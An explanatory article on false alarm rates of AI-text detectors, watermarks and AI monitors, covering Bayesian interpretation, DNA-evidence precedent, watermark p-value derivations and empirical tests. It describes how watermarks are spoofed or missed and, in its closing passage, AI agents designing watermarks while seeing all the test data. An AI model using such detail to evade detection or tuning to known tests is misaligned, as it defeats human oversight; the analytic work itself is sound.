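# False Alarm Guarantees for AI Detectors and Monitors: When They Mislead Decision Makers

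## What a false alarm rate says and what a decision maker needs to know

A false alarm rate, which research papers usually call the false positive rate, is the share of innocent items that a detector flags. Developers and sellers state this rate for software that looks for machine-written text or for a hidden mark in a model's output, and for systems that watch AI models for misbehaviour. The stated rates range from one in a hundred down to one in a million. The chance that a flag is wrong is a different quantity and can be many times larger, but the people who have to act on a flag, such as teachers, editors or security staff, often confuse the two.

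Suppose a detector flags a student's essay as AI-written, and its maker states a false alarm rate of 1%. Turnitin, a company whose software checks student papers, launched a detector with roughly this rate in 2023. THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023) reports that the company's chief product officer, Annie Chechitelli, described the rate as one human-written document in 100 being incorrectly flagged. The rate is the share of human-written essays that get flagged, so it does not mean that a flagged student is 99% likely to have used AI. To work out that likelihood, a teacher also needs to know what share of AI-written essays the detector catches and what share of all the submitted essays were AI-written.

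### The terms, counted on 1,000 essays

Imagine that a college collects 1,000 essays. AI wrote 100 of them and students wrote 900, and the detector sorts them as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Human-written | 9 | 891 | 900 |
| Total | 89 | 911 | 1,000 |

The false alarm rate comes from only the human-written row, where 9 of 900 items are flagged, or 1%. The detection rate is the share of items truly of the kind sought that are flagged. It comes from the row above, and here it is 80 of 100, or 80%. The base rate is the share of all checked items that are of that kind, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are of that kind. It comes from the "Flagged" column, and here it is 80 of 89, or about 90%. The other 9 flagged items are human-written, so a teacher who knows nothing else about the flagged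 student should put the chance of innocence near 10%, ten times the stated false alarm rate.

Many detectors compute a score and flag only the items above some threshold. A score allows a finer measure, the p-value: the probability that an innocent item would score at least as high as this one, if the test's assumptions hold. If 3 of 1,000 human-written essays score at least as high as the student's, the p-value is 0.003. A p-value describes one essay, while a false alarm rate describes a rule for flagging essays. The two are related, because a detector that flags everything with a p-value of 0.01 or less has a false alarm rate of at most 1%. Both calculations assume the item is innocent, so neither can give the probability that it is.

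The likelihood ratio compares the two rows of the table. It is how many times more probable the result is if the claim is true than if it is false. At the rates above, the detector would flag 800 of 1,000 AI-written essays and 10 of 1,000 human-written ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 80. With a 1% false alarm rate, the ratio can be at most 100, which would require flagging every AI-written essay, but there is no guaranteed minimum. Software that flagged 1% of essays at random would also have a 1% false alarm rate, but its likelihood ratio would be 1, so its flags would provide no evidence that an essay was AI-written.

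### From the flag to the student

Bayes' rule combines these quantities. Its odds form is the easiest to use:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that AI wrote the essay before anyone looks at the flag, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The rule follows from the ordinary form of Bayes' theorem, in which the probability of AI authorship given a flag equals the base rate times the detection rate, divided by the overall probability of a flag. The probability of human authorship given a flag has the same divisor, so dividing the first probability by the second cancels it and leaves the two ratios in the rule.

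At a second college, AI wrote only 10 of 1,000 essays, so the prior odds are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 80 gives posterior odds of 80 to 99. The probability that AI wrote a flagged essay is therefore 80/179, or about 45%, so a flag from the same detector is more likely to be wrong than right at this college.

The base rate is only a starting point for the prior odds. A teacher who watched the student draft the essay in class should set them lower, and one who found invented references in it should set them higher. No finite likelihood ratio leads to certainty. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) points out that a probability of exactly 1 would require that no human could have produced the text, which is a strong claim to make about ordinary prose.

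Detectors often display a percentage that readers can easily mistake for the result of this calculation. Schnell gives the example of a screen that shows "98% AI-generated". That number might be the probability that AI wrote the text, a raw model score made to look like a probability, a percentile within a reference collection, or an estimate of the share of sentences that look machine-made. Even a true probability would depend on the mix of human and AI texts that the detector's maker assumed, so a detector tuned on equal numbers of each would give badly wrong probabilities in a class where few students use AI.

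Sellers also confuse the false alarm rate with the share of flags that are wrong (one minus precision), a mistake lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. Chechitelli's *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences of our AI writing detection* gives a false positive rate of around 4% for single sentences, then explains it as a 4% likelihood that a highlighted sentence is human-written. Suppose people wrote 900 of 1,000 sentences, and the detector flags 4% of the human sentences and 80% of the AI sentences. It then highlights 36 human sentences and 80 AI sentences, so 31% of the highlighted sentences are human-written. Another company post, Turnitin's *Understanding false positives within our AI writing detection capabilities*, puts a false positive rate under 1% next to the assurance that "if we say there's AI writing, we're very sure there is".

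A false alarm rate also depends on what the seller counts as innocent. Turnitin defines a false positive as a fully human-written text that its software identifies as AI-generated, so the count may exclude a student who wrote an essay alone and let a permitted tool correct the grammar. The company's stated rate of under 1% applies only to documents with 20% or more AI writing. A fully human document contains no AI writing, so the 20% must refer to the detector's own score. In effect, Turnitin treats a document as flagged only if it scores 20% or more, and the stated rate does not apply when a teacher acts on a score of 12%.

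### Where the stated rate comes from

A nominal rate is the false alarm rate that a seller claims or that follows from a proof or a threshold setting. An empirical rate is one that somebody has measured on real items known to be innocent. Before anyone has measured the empirical rate, how much trust the nominal rate deserves depends a good deal on where it came from.

Some nominal false alarm rates come from a mathematical proof, mainly those of watermark detectors. A language model writes one word at a time, and often several words would work equally well. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Normally a random number determines the choice. With a watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine it instead. The result still looks random to a reader, but anyone who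 has the key can check whether a long run of choices fits it. Text from any other source should fit the key only by chance, and a developer can calculate how likely that is. In the simplest designs, the calculation resembles the one for guessing coin tosses, where the chance of getting 600 or more right out of 1,000 is below one in a billion. The developer can therefore work out a false alarm rate before testing any human-written text, provided the assumptions behind the calculation hold.

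"Innocent" here means only that the text does not carry the mark. A person's own essay may carry it if Claude, Anthropic's AI model, translated the essay. Anthropic's help page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, accordingly calls a detected mark "not fully conclusive". Neither explanation gives a false alarm rate. Outsiders also cannot easily measure one, because Anthropic has opened its detector only to selected organisations. In *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, Stellman (2026) noted in November that most people still had no way to test a text for the mark.

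Other nominal rates come from a threshold. Detectors that judge by writing style have no key to check, so they score a text on habits of phrasing and flag it if the score is above the threshold. Anthropic mentions the formula "this isn't X, it's Y" and a fondness for the word "quietly" as examples of such habits. The usual way to set the threshold is to run the detector on a calibration set, a collection of items known to be innocent, and choose a value that only the tolerated share exceeds. With 1,000 human-written essays and a target of 1%, the threshold goes just below the tenth-highest score. Monitors of AI misbehaviour often work in the same way. They read a model's outputs, reasoning, actions or internal states and flag apparent misbehaviour or misuse, and their operators can set the threshold using records of harmless work.

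A false alarm rate measured on a calibration set applies to new items only to the extent that they resemble the items in that set. The size of the set also limits how low a rate it can support. For example, 1,000 essays are too few to show that a detector falsely flags only one in a million. According to THE Journal, Turnitin confirmed its 1% figure on 800,000 pieces of writing from before GPT models, which is enough to make the figure credible for student writing of that period.

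Finally, a seller may simply assert a number. Workado advertised its AI Content Detector as "98 percent" accurate. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, alleged that independent testing on general-purpose text had found the tool 53% accurate. Guessing would score 50% on an even mix of human and AI texts. Workado had said it developed the tool on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing. The FTC's final order bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them.

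Buyers could have learned little about false alarms even from a well-supported accuracy figure, because accuracy counts false alarms and misses together. At the college where AI wrote 10 of 1,000 essays, a detector that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate.

Courts heard bare assertions like this long before AI. *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods* (Kaye and Stern, 2025), a chapter of a manual for American judges, describes *State v. Garrison*, a murder case that reached the Arizona Supreme Court in 1978. A dentist testified that the probability of two sets of teeth being identical in such a case was about "eight in one million". He did not know the formula behind the figure, only that it was "computerized".

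### DNA evidence as a precedent

The longest-running debate over numbers of this kind concerns DNA evidence. A DNA profile is a short list of numbers, not a reading of the whole genome. *Reference Guide on Human DNA Identification Evidence* (Kaye, 2025) explains that laboratories count how many times a short sequence, such as GATA, repeats at fixed places on the chromosomes. A person has two counts at each place, one from each parent, and the American national database now uses 20 places. The random match probability is the chance that an unrelated person shares a given profile. To calculate it, analysts estimate from population samples how common each count is, and then multiply. If one count makes up 10% of those in the population and another 50%, then about 2 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 10%, of people have that pair. Nine independent places with pairs this common give a probability of one in a billion.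 This is in effect a false alarm rate for innocent suspects. It is derived from a model, much as a watermark's rate is, and it holds only if the laboratory made no mistake.

Early promoters of DNA evidence made claims much like those on AI detectors' sales pages. Thompson (2012) writes that they called the tests virtually infallible from the beginning, and that appellate courts often repeated the claim, which the tiny match probabilities seemed to support. In the late 1980s few defendants called their own experts. Then defence experts attacked the laboratory work, and some prominent scientists attacked the population model used to calculate the match probabilities, until the supreme courts of several states found that the method lacked general acceptance. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences proposed a more cautious calculation in 1992. A second committee concluded in 1996 that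 the usual method was generally sound, and courts resumed admitting the figures. That still left open how jurors should interpret them. The 1996 committee also drafted a jury instruction, reprinted by Kaye, which explains that the number assumes nobody mishandled the samples and "does not by itself tell you the probability that the defendant is innocent". The same caution applies when a teacher uses a detector's false alarm rate to judge whether a student is innocent.

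The comparison is weaker in one important respect: a person's DNA profile stays almost the same, while human writing and AI models both change. Nearly all of a person's cells carry copies of the DNA in one fertilised egg, and later mutations rarely affect the places that laboratories test. For a retrial in 2008, a California laboratory could still type a murder victim's DNA with a newer method, although the first trial had taken place in 1990 and the sample had probably degraded. Schnell describes a detector's targets as "two moving families": companies replace their models, people edit what the models produce, and writers adapt to the tools they use. Turnitin could be sure that people had written its 800,000 test papers because the papers were old. But their age also means they cannot be used to measure how often the detector flags students who have since grown up reading and imitating AI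 prose. A watermark's false alarm rate is less affected by these changes because it depends on a secret key and not on how people write, though it relies on assumptions of its own.

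## How a watermark's false alarm bound is derived and what it assumes

To calculate a watermark's false alarm rate, a developer takes any text that a person has already finished and imagines drawing a key at random. The key assigns each word a score, effectively by coin toss, so the developer can work out the probability of any total score. The result depends on how the scheme assigns the scores and on whether they behave like independent coin tosses.

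### How a key steers the choice of words

A language model chooses each token, a word or piece of a word, from a vocabulary that typically has 50,000 or more. Before each choice, the watermarking software usually runs the key and the last few tokens (the context) through a hash function, whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input. That output seeds a random number generator, which assigns a number to every token in the vocabulary. Anyone who has the key can later repeat these steps on a finished text and recover each token's number without running the language model.

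*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the greenlist scheme, in which the random numbers divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list before every token. The simplest version forbids red tokens, which damages the text wherever only one continuation makes sense. For example, a model that has just written "Barack" may be unable to write "Obama". A softer version adds a constant to the model's internal score for every green token. With a constant of 2, the weight of each green token grows by a factor of e², or about 7.4. If two words were equally likely and only one of them is green, the model now picks the green one 88% of the time. A word that was almost certain stays almost certain, even if it is red. The detector looks for the watermark by counting green tokens.

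Scott Aaronson proposed a different rule in 2022. *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking* (Lattimore, 2026) sets it out step by step. Each candidate token gets a random number r between 0 and 1, and the model picks the token with the highest value of r^(1/p), where p is the probability the model gave that token. In the sentence about cold weather, the candidates might be "overcast" (p = 0.5, r = 0.6) and "grey" (p = 0.4, r = 0.9). The model writes "grey" because 0.9^2.5 = 0.77 is higher than 0.6² = 0.36. It would not pick a synonym with p = 0.001 even if r were 0.99, because 0.99^1000 is nearly zero. Averaged over keys, the model picks each token with probability p. The detector recovers the r behind each token in the text and adds up −ln(1 − r). This term is 2.3 for "grey" and averages 1 for a token chosen without the key.

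*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which chooses each token through a knockout tournament. In a tournament with three layers, the model draws eight candidate tokens according to its usual probabilities, possibly with repeats. Three random functions, seeded by the key and the last four tokens, each give every candidate a 0 or a 1. The candidates compete in pairs, and the one with the higher value under the first function advances, with ties broken at random. The second function decides the next round, and the third decides the final. The paper generally uses 30 layers, which would require drawing more than a billion candidates for each token, but software can calculate the tournament's effect on the probabilities directly instead.

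When two different tokens compete in the first layer, the winner has a 1 three times out of four, because it has a 0 only if both tokens do. When both competitors are the same token, the winner has a 1 only half the time, which is the rate for unmarked text. A passage in which each next token was effectively certain therefore carries no mark. The basic detector averages all the zeros and ones across the text.

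### How high unmarked text scores by chance

Kirchenbauer and colleagues test the hypothesis that whoever produced the text had no knowledge of the rule behind the lists. If the hypothesis is true, each token is green with probability γ, the green list's share of the vocabulary. The number of green tokens in a text of T tokens then follows a binomial distribution, the distribution for repeated tosses of a biased coin. Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023), in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, use it to calculate the exact p-value of a count s:

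p-value = sum, for k from s to T, of C(T, k) × γ^k × (1 − γ)^(T − k)

Here C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens out of T.

Suppose a text has 256 tokens and a quarter of the vocabulary is green. Unmarked text has 64 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √(256 × 0.25 × 0.75), or 6.9. A text with 92 green tokens is about four standard deviations above the average. Its exact p-value is 6.5 in 100,000.

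Kirchenbauer and colleagues instead computed a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average, and took the p-value from a normal distribution. For 92 green tokens this gives 2.7 in 100,000, which is too small by a factor of 2.4. The normal distribution is symmetric, but when fewer than half of all tokens are green, the true distribution has a longer tail on the high side. They propose flagging a text when z exceeds 4 and give the false alarm rate as 3 in 100,000. At this length 92 is the lowest count that passes, so the true rate is 6.5 in 100,000 even if every other assumption holds.

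The error grows further out in the tail. The opening example in their paper is a 36-token passage with 28 green tokens, where 9 would be expected by chance. The paper gives the probability of this as 6 × 10⁻¹⁴, but the exact binomial value is about 5 × 10⁻¹¹, hundreds of times larger. Either value is convincing evidence that the passage is watermarked. But a developer who used the same approximation to set a threshold for one false alarm in a billion would get more false alarms than that.

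Aaronson's score has an exact formula too. On unmarked text, each r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so each −ln(1 − r) follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. The sum over T tokens follows a gamma distribution with mean T and standard deviation √T, and the p-value of a score s is

p-value = e^(−s) × (1 + s + s²/2! + … + s^(T−1)/(T−1)!)

For 256 tokens the average is 256 and the standard deviation 16. The normal approximation again gives p-values that are too small:

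| Result on unmarked text | Exact p-value | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Greenlist, 92 of 256 tokens green | 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Greenlist, 28 of 36 tokens green | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Aaronson's score of 320 on 256 tokens | 9.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |

For SynthID-Text, zeros and ones should be equally common in unmarked text. With 30 layers, 256 tokens yield 7,680 of them, so the detector is in effect counting heads in 7,680 tosses of a fair coin. Omidi, Dong and Wang (2026), in *On Google’s SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System*, give the threshold for a chosen false alarm rate with m layers and T tokens:

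threshold = 1/2 + z / (2√(mT))

Here z is the z-score that unmarked text exceeds with the chosen probability. For a rate of 1%, z is 2.33 and the detector flags a text when more than 51.3% of the values are ones. For a rate of one in a million, z is 4.75 and the threshold is 52.7%. This formula also relies on the bell curve, but with thousands of fair tosses the approximation adds little error.

Lowering the false alarm rate from one in a hundred to one in a million thus takes only a small rise in the threshold, but the detector then misses more watermarked text. None of these p-value formulas gives the detection rate, which depends on how much choice the model had. Kirchenbauer and colleagues watermarked 200-token continuations of news-like text and detected 98.4% of them at a threshold of z = 4. The missed passages were mostly ones where the model had little choice of words, typically copies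 or near copies of human text it had memorised.

### What has to be true for the formulas to hold

The formulas assume that scores are independent, but repeated text violates this assumption. The same key and context always produce the same green list, so if "Obama" is green after "Barack" once, it is green every time. Kirchenbauer and colleagues warn that human-written text that often repeats such a pair could set off the detector.

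If the pair occurs 20 times in the 256-token text and nothing else repeats, all 20 occurrences are green with one key in four. The chance of reaching 92 green tokens is about 3% with those keys and negligible with the rest. Averaged over all keys, the false alarm rate for this text is about 0.8%, more than 100 times the formula's 6.5 in 100,000.

The usual remedy is to count each combination of context and token only once. A longer context also helps, because long runs of tokens seldom recur, but changing one word then disturbs the scores of more of the words after it. Fernandez and colleagues measured far more false alarms on Wikipedia text than the older method had predicted, and they recommend using exact formulas and removing repeats. SynthID-Text switches the watermark off when a context recurs while the model is writing. This protects the quality of the model's prose, but the detector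 still has to discard repeats in human writing.

The text must also have arisen independently of the key, which human authorship does not guarantee. A person who quotes a paragraph from a marked answer has never seen the key, but the key helped determine the paragraph's wording. Someone who has worked out part of the rule can also deliberately write text that scores high. Dathathri and colleagues list this kind of forgery, called spoofing, among the known weaknesses of such watermarks. The p-value formulas assume that neither case has occurred, so a tiny p-value cannot rule them out.

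Besides the key, the detector needs the right tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Tokenizers differ between models. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) reports that the open model Qwen splits a long number into single digits, while Claude appears to split it into groups of three. A detector with the wrong tokenizer or key reconstructs the wrong random numbers, so marked text scores like unmarked text. This causes misses, not false alarms, because a person's essay is unrelated to any key, right or wrong. However, the false alarm rate does rise if an operator tries several keys and reports only the best score.

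Finally, the formulas treat the numbers as truly random, although a computer generates them from the key and the text. Lattimore acknowledges that the statistical assumptions are therefore not strictly correct. Cryptographic arguments could in principle justify them, with certain changes to how the scheme generates the numbers. A weak hash function makes the problem worse because it can give different contexts the same seed, which has the same effect as repetition even when the text doesn't repeat.

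### An average over keys and the key in use

Even when all these conditions hold, the calculation gives an average over every key the developer might have drawn. But a working detector typically uses one key, or a few, for a long time. *AutoMark* (Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev, 2026) distinguishes a guarantee averaged over keys from one that holds for a particular key. The researchers used AI agents to invent new watermarks, so they needed criteria precise enough to reject a scheme that only looked reliable.

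Their first criterion is soundness over the key. For any fixed text and any threshold α, the share of keys under which the text gets a p-value of α or less must be at most α. The exact formulas above meet this criterion if their assumptions hold. One of the agents' early schemes did not, because it combined a watermark test with a style classifier. The classifier gave the same result under every key, so averaging over keys could not reduce its false alarms. The scheme flagged 31% of unmarked AI-written replies at a nominal rate of 1%.

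A scheme can satisfy this criterion and still be useless. Gloaguen and colleagues describe a detector that uses the key to divide the vocabulary at random into 100 classes and flags a text if its last token belongs to the first class. Any given text has a 1% chance of being flagged when the key is random. But most texts end with a full stop, so if the developer draws a key that puts the full stop in the first class, the detector flags most human writing. Under nearly all other keys, it flags hardly anything. The 1% rate is an average over keys, and people whose essays are checked with the unlucky key face a much higher rate.

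The stricter criterion is soundness given a key. For a particular body of unmarked text, such as English school essays, at most a fraction β of keys may give a false alarm rate above α. The researchers set β at 5%.

Any scheme that is sound over the key can meet the stricter criterion if the detector multiplies its p-values by 1/β, here 20. To flag a text at a nominal 1%, the detector then needs an original p-value of 0.05% or less. Averaged over keys, at most 0.05% of unmarked texts get a p-value that low. At most 5% of keys can therefore have a false alarm rate above 1%, because a larger share would push the average above 5% × 1% = 0.05%. For the last-token detector, the multiplication raises the lowest possible p-value from 1% to 20%, so it never flags anything at a nominal 1%.

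The corrected guarantee still allows up to one key in 20 to be bad for each body of text, and the keys that are bad for essays may differ from those that are bad for computer code. A body of text can be one person's writing. If a student's favourite phrases happen to score high under the key in use, the detector could flag one of their essays after another, so a second flag may add much less evidence than its p-value suggests.

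To find out how often schemes violate the criterion, Gloaguen and colleagues drew 1,000 keys and ran each on 20,000 unmarked texts, half of them chatbot replies and half Wikipedia articles in ten languages. The tested configurations of Aaronson's scheme and SynthID failed, while a third established scheme, TextSeal, passed. Of the 52 schemes the agents submitted, 23 would have failed without the multipliers the agents had added.

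The schemes that failed probably exceeded the nominal false alarm rate only slightly. With 20,000 texts per key, a key counts against a scheme once about 1.2% of the texts are flagged at a nominal 1%. The smallest multiplier that would let a scheme pass was 1.08 or less for all but one of the agents' submissions, and a multiplier of 1.08 lowers the threshold from 1% to only about 0.93%. The researchers' explanation is that a large and varied collection of texts draws on so many different random numbers that averaging over texts under one key works almost as well as averaging over keys. Compared with the smallest sufficient multiplier, the full multiplier of 20 reduced the detection rate for paraphrased text by an average of 16.3 percentage points.

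Neither failure rules out the underlying scheme. For Aaronson's scheme, the researchers replaced the gamma formula with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the whole set of r values with an even spread. For SynthID, they used a weighted average and a normal approximation. A pass means only that the test found no violation on chatbot replies and encyclopedia articles. Completed forms or contracts share far more of their wording, so the false alarm rate for a single key is averaged over less varied text. A developer who expects to check such documents has more reason to use the multiplier of 20, or at least to measure the rate on those documents with the key in use.

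### The watermarks in use and their published rates

Google has used SynthID-Text in its Gemini chatbot since at least 2024. Before the launch, it compared users' ratings of nearly 20 million marked and unmarked responses, but that experiment tested the quality of the answers, not false alarms. In the published detection tests, Dathathri and colleagues set the false alarm rate at 1% to compare SynthID-Text with other schemes at the same rate. This laboratory setting is not a measurement of the error rate of the detector that Google runs in production.

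Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models would carry a version of SynthID-Text, partly to comply with European rules. It has since added the mark to older models. Its help page listed 19 marked models in early December. For six of the older ones, Anthropic warns that text may not reliably carry the mark if a user changes certain sampling settings, which leads to misses. The help page still gave no false alarm rate in December.

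Outsiders cannot derive the missing false alarm rate for Claude. They would need to know how the detector scores a text, what its threshold is and how it treats repeats. According to Desyatirikov, Anthropic has not disclosed the context length, the schedule for changing keys or the rules for repeated contexts.

Desyatirikov's audit offers a hint about the keys. It had Claude models write out a 40-digit number and then choose one of four fruits. Nine versions of the number differed only in the last digit, which would change the context for a watermark and so the fruit it favours. In September 2026, when Anthropic did not yet list Claude Sonnet 5 as marked, the share of answers naming the fruit the model chose most often varied by 12 percentage points across the nine numbers. In November, after Anthropic had listed the model as marked, the share varied by 47 points on the same prompts, in a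 pattern close to that of another marked model, Claude Fable 5.1.

The evidence is not conclusive. Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had also begun to mark, showed no comparable change, and the planned test on Fable settled nothing because the model refused many of the prompts. Desyatirikov favors the explanation that the marked models share watermark keys. If so, a key that happened to match some group's ordinary writing would raise that group's false alarm rate in checks for every model that shares the key. Only a test with Anthropic's own detector could reveal this.

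## Testing a watermark's bound on text that carries no mark

Anyone who holds a watermark key can check the calculated false alarm rate by running the detector on unmarked text and counting the flags. A single text can be enough to refute the calculation, but confirming a rate of one false alarm in a million takes about three million texts.

### How to run the test

The developer first collects unmarked text of every kind that the detector will be used on. At a university, this includes essays, reference lists, computer code, laboratory reports written to a template, and work in other languages. The collection should also include unmarked replies from AI models, since flagging these would also be a false alarm. The texts should be similar in length to those the detector will check in use, because some formulas fail on short texts.

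A developer can easily get unmarked text for testing a watermark by drawing a fresh key that no model has used, because all existing text is unmarked with respect to that key. Testing a key that is already in use takes more care, because some of the collected text may have come from the marked model. The developer can avoid this problem by using text written before the key came into use.

The developer then runs the detector on all the texts under several keys, records every p-value, and compares the nominal rate with the empirical one at each threshold that someone might use. Out of 100,000 results, about 1,000 should have a p-value of 0.01 or less, about 100 should have 0.001 or less, and about 10 should have 0.0001 or less. A good match at 1% is weak evidence of a good match at lower thresholds, where errors tend to be larger.

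If the formula is exact, the p-values of unmarked texts are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Schemes that count green tokens produce p-values in steps, so for them at most 1% of p-values should be 0.01 or less, at most 2% should be 0.02 or less, and so on. Too many small p-values mean extra false alarms, while too few mean that the detector misses marked text it could catch without exceeding its nominal false alarm rate. Because this check uses every p-value and not only the few in the tail, it can expose some faults with a few thousand texts. However, an even spread does not prove that the tail is right, because a fault may affect only one text in 10,000.

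### A million results on Wikipedia text

Until 2023, researchers had checked the false alarm rates of text watermarks on only about 500 unmarked texts, which was too few to notice a serious error. If a formula gives a false alarm rate of 3 in 100,000 but the true rate is 1 in 1,000, a test on 500 texts has a 61% chance of producing no false alarms.

Fernandez and colleagues ran the first large test, using the greenlist scheme, with a quarter of the vocabulary green, and Aaronson's scheme. Both schemes had relied on the normal approximation for their p-values. The team took 100,000 passages of 256 tokens from Wikipedia in several languages and scored each one under 10 keys, which gave a million results for each scheme and context length.

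The empirical false alarm rates were far above the nominal ones, and the p-values were not uniform. Longer contexts narrowed the gap, but reliable p-values would have required contexts of well over eight tokens, which would make the mark too easy to remove by editing.

Replacing the normal approximation with exact formulas helped, especially at low rates, but the empirical rates were still too high. One ordinary passage, from an article on the insect genus *Nesothrips*, got a p-value of 10⁻²¹ under the greenlist scheme. More than half of its tokens must have been green, compared with an expected quarter. The passage contained a list, and the same few tokens recurred at each new item. If the formula had been right, the chance of seeing such a p-value in a million results would have been at most one in a thousand trillion, so this passage alone was enough to refute it.

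The false alarm rate rises quickly with the number of repeats. A pair of context and token that occurs 20 times in 256 tokens raises the rate to about 0.8%. If the pair occurs 30 times, one key in four makes all 30 of those tokens green, where 7.5 would be expected. The excess of 22.5 is about 3.2 standard deviations, and with a threshold of four, the rest of the passage supplies the remaining excess about 22% of the time. Averaged over all keys, the false alarm rate is about 5.6%.

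To remove repeats, Fernandez and colleagues tried skipping a token whenever its context had already occurred in the text, and skipping it only when the same context and token had already occurred together. They preferred the second method because it leaves more tokens to count and so detects more marked text. With the exact formulas, this method made the empirical false alarm rates agree with the nominal ones for every context length except zero.

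With a context length of zero, each key gives one fixed green list for the whole text, and the empirical false alarm rate remained slightly too high. This is probably because the test used only ten keys, too few to average out the differences between their lists. Common words appear in nearly every passage, so if the ten lists happened to make many of those words green, nearly all of the 100,000 passages would have scored a little higher.

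In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues tested their own greenlist scheme and also found slightly more false alarms than the p-values implied. Counting each repeated sequence only once removed the discrepancy, confirming that repetition caused it. The size of the error depends on the text. Lists and tables repeat themselves most, but *Optimal Detection for Language Watermarks with Pseudorandom Collision* (2025) gives examples of repeated phrases from classic literature and finds that repetition in human writing also raises the false alarm rate of a test set at a nominal 5%.

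A test that averages over many varied texts can miss a few very bad ones. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore added a test that holds the text fixed and varies the key. They scored each of 200 unmarked texts under 20,000 random keys, at nominal rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%. A scheme fails if even one text is flagged under too many keys. At a nominal 1%, a text should be flagged under about 200 of the 20,000 keys, and the cutoff works out at roughly 270. The passage with the pair repeated 30 times would stand out clearly, because around 1,100 of the 20,000 keys would give it a score above four standard deviations, while the formula predicts one or two. A developer who suspects that contracts or forms will cause trouble can run a few of them under thousands of keys as an easy first check.

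### Errors with other causes

Real text departs from coin tosses through repetition, and also because words depend on their neighbours. This dependence matters for schemes that mark pairs of words. *TANGO* (Arabi, Weinberger and colleagues, 2026) presents such a scheme for diffusion language models, which fill in the words of a text in no fixed order. The key assigns each token in the vocabulary one of a few colours, and the watermark favours pairs of nearby tokens whose colours satisfy a secret rule. With three colours, a third of the pairs in unmarked text should satisfy the rule by chance.

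One version of the watermark gave the same colour to tokens with similar meanings, so that the mark would survive when someone replaced a word with a synonym. But words with similar meanings tend to occur near each other, so ordinary text satisfied the watermark's colour rule too often. The detector flagged 60% of unmarked texts when the watermark used two colours and 30.5% when it used three. The researchers instead adopted a colouring that sorts tokens along a secret direction in the space of meanings and cuts the sorted list into equal parts, which brought the false alarm rate close to its nominal value.

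Even then the formula was not exact. The average score on unmarked text should be zero. Under the default key, the average for pairs of adjacent tokens ranged from 0.93 standard deviations below zero to 0.98 above, depending on which version of the rule the detector checked. If the spread of scores stays the same, a shift of 0.98 turns a nominal 1% false alarm rate into about 9%. Pairing each token with the one two places back reduced the largest upward shift to 0.24, which would turn 1% into just under 2%. Arabi and colleagues therefore set the threshold for each language model using unmarked text instead of relying on the formula.

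The next example starts from a formula that should err on the side of caution. Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk (2026), in *Lagrange Interpolation-Based Multi-Bit Watermark for Large Language Models*, describe a watermark that carries an identifier, such as a user's number. It encodes the identifier as a straight line. The detector cuts the text into blocks, turns each block into a point, and flags the text if enough of the points lie on one line. If the points from unmarked text are random, the false alarm rate is at most

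C(N, k) × 2^(−n(k − 2))

where N is the number of points, k is the number that must lie on one line, and n is the number of bits in each coordinate. With 26 points, 8 bits and a threshold of five points, the bound is 65,780 / 16,777,216, or 0.39%. It adds up the probabilities for every possible line and every set of five points, which counts some cases more than once and so should overstate the true rate.

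The researchers then ran the detector on 6,791 human-written answers, each cut to 208 tokens. They used one random key for each block length. The table gives their rates as numbers of texts.

| Identifier | Points needed on one line | Most flags expected under the bound | Flags counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 5 | 26.6 | 35 |
| 16 bits | 6 | 0.36 | 2 |
| 20 bits | 4 | 31.4 | 32 |
| 20 bits | 5 | 0.10 | 1 |
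| 24 bits | 4 | 0.96 | 3 |
| 24 bits | 5 | 0.0006 | 1 |
| 32 bits | 3 | 29.6 | 31 |
| 32 bits | 4 | 0.001 | 0 |

The number of flags exceeds the bound in seven of the eight rows. Several of these differences could be due to chance, such as 32 flags against a bound of 31.4. Even a difference as large as 35 flags against 26.6 would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The strongest evidence is the single flag in a row where the bound allows 0.0006. This would happen by chance in fewer than one test in a thousand, so real text almost certainly violates the assumption that the points are random.

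Janas and colleagues conclude that developers can use the formula to choose thresholds for targets of 1% and 0.1%, where every measured rate stayed below the target, but not for 0.01%, where the rates for three of the four identifier sizes were too high. To explain the high rates, they point to the uneven frequencies of real words and to their use of a single key. Repetition may also contribute, because the detector counts exact copies of a point more than once.

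The evidence for the last point is weak, because two of those three rates are each based on a single flagged text. A detector with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 would flag at least one of 6,791 texts about half the time. The test gives good reason to distrust the formula at low rates, but it is too small to measure the real rates.

### Test texts that were too narrow or already known

A large test can still mislead if it leaves out a kind of text or if the developer has tuned the detector to the test data. Gloaguen and colleagues found examples of both when they let AI agents invent watermarks. An early version of their set-up automatically checked for false alarms on 5,000 English web texts, all written by people, using one fixed key. The agents could see all the test data.

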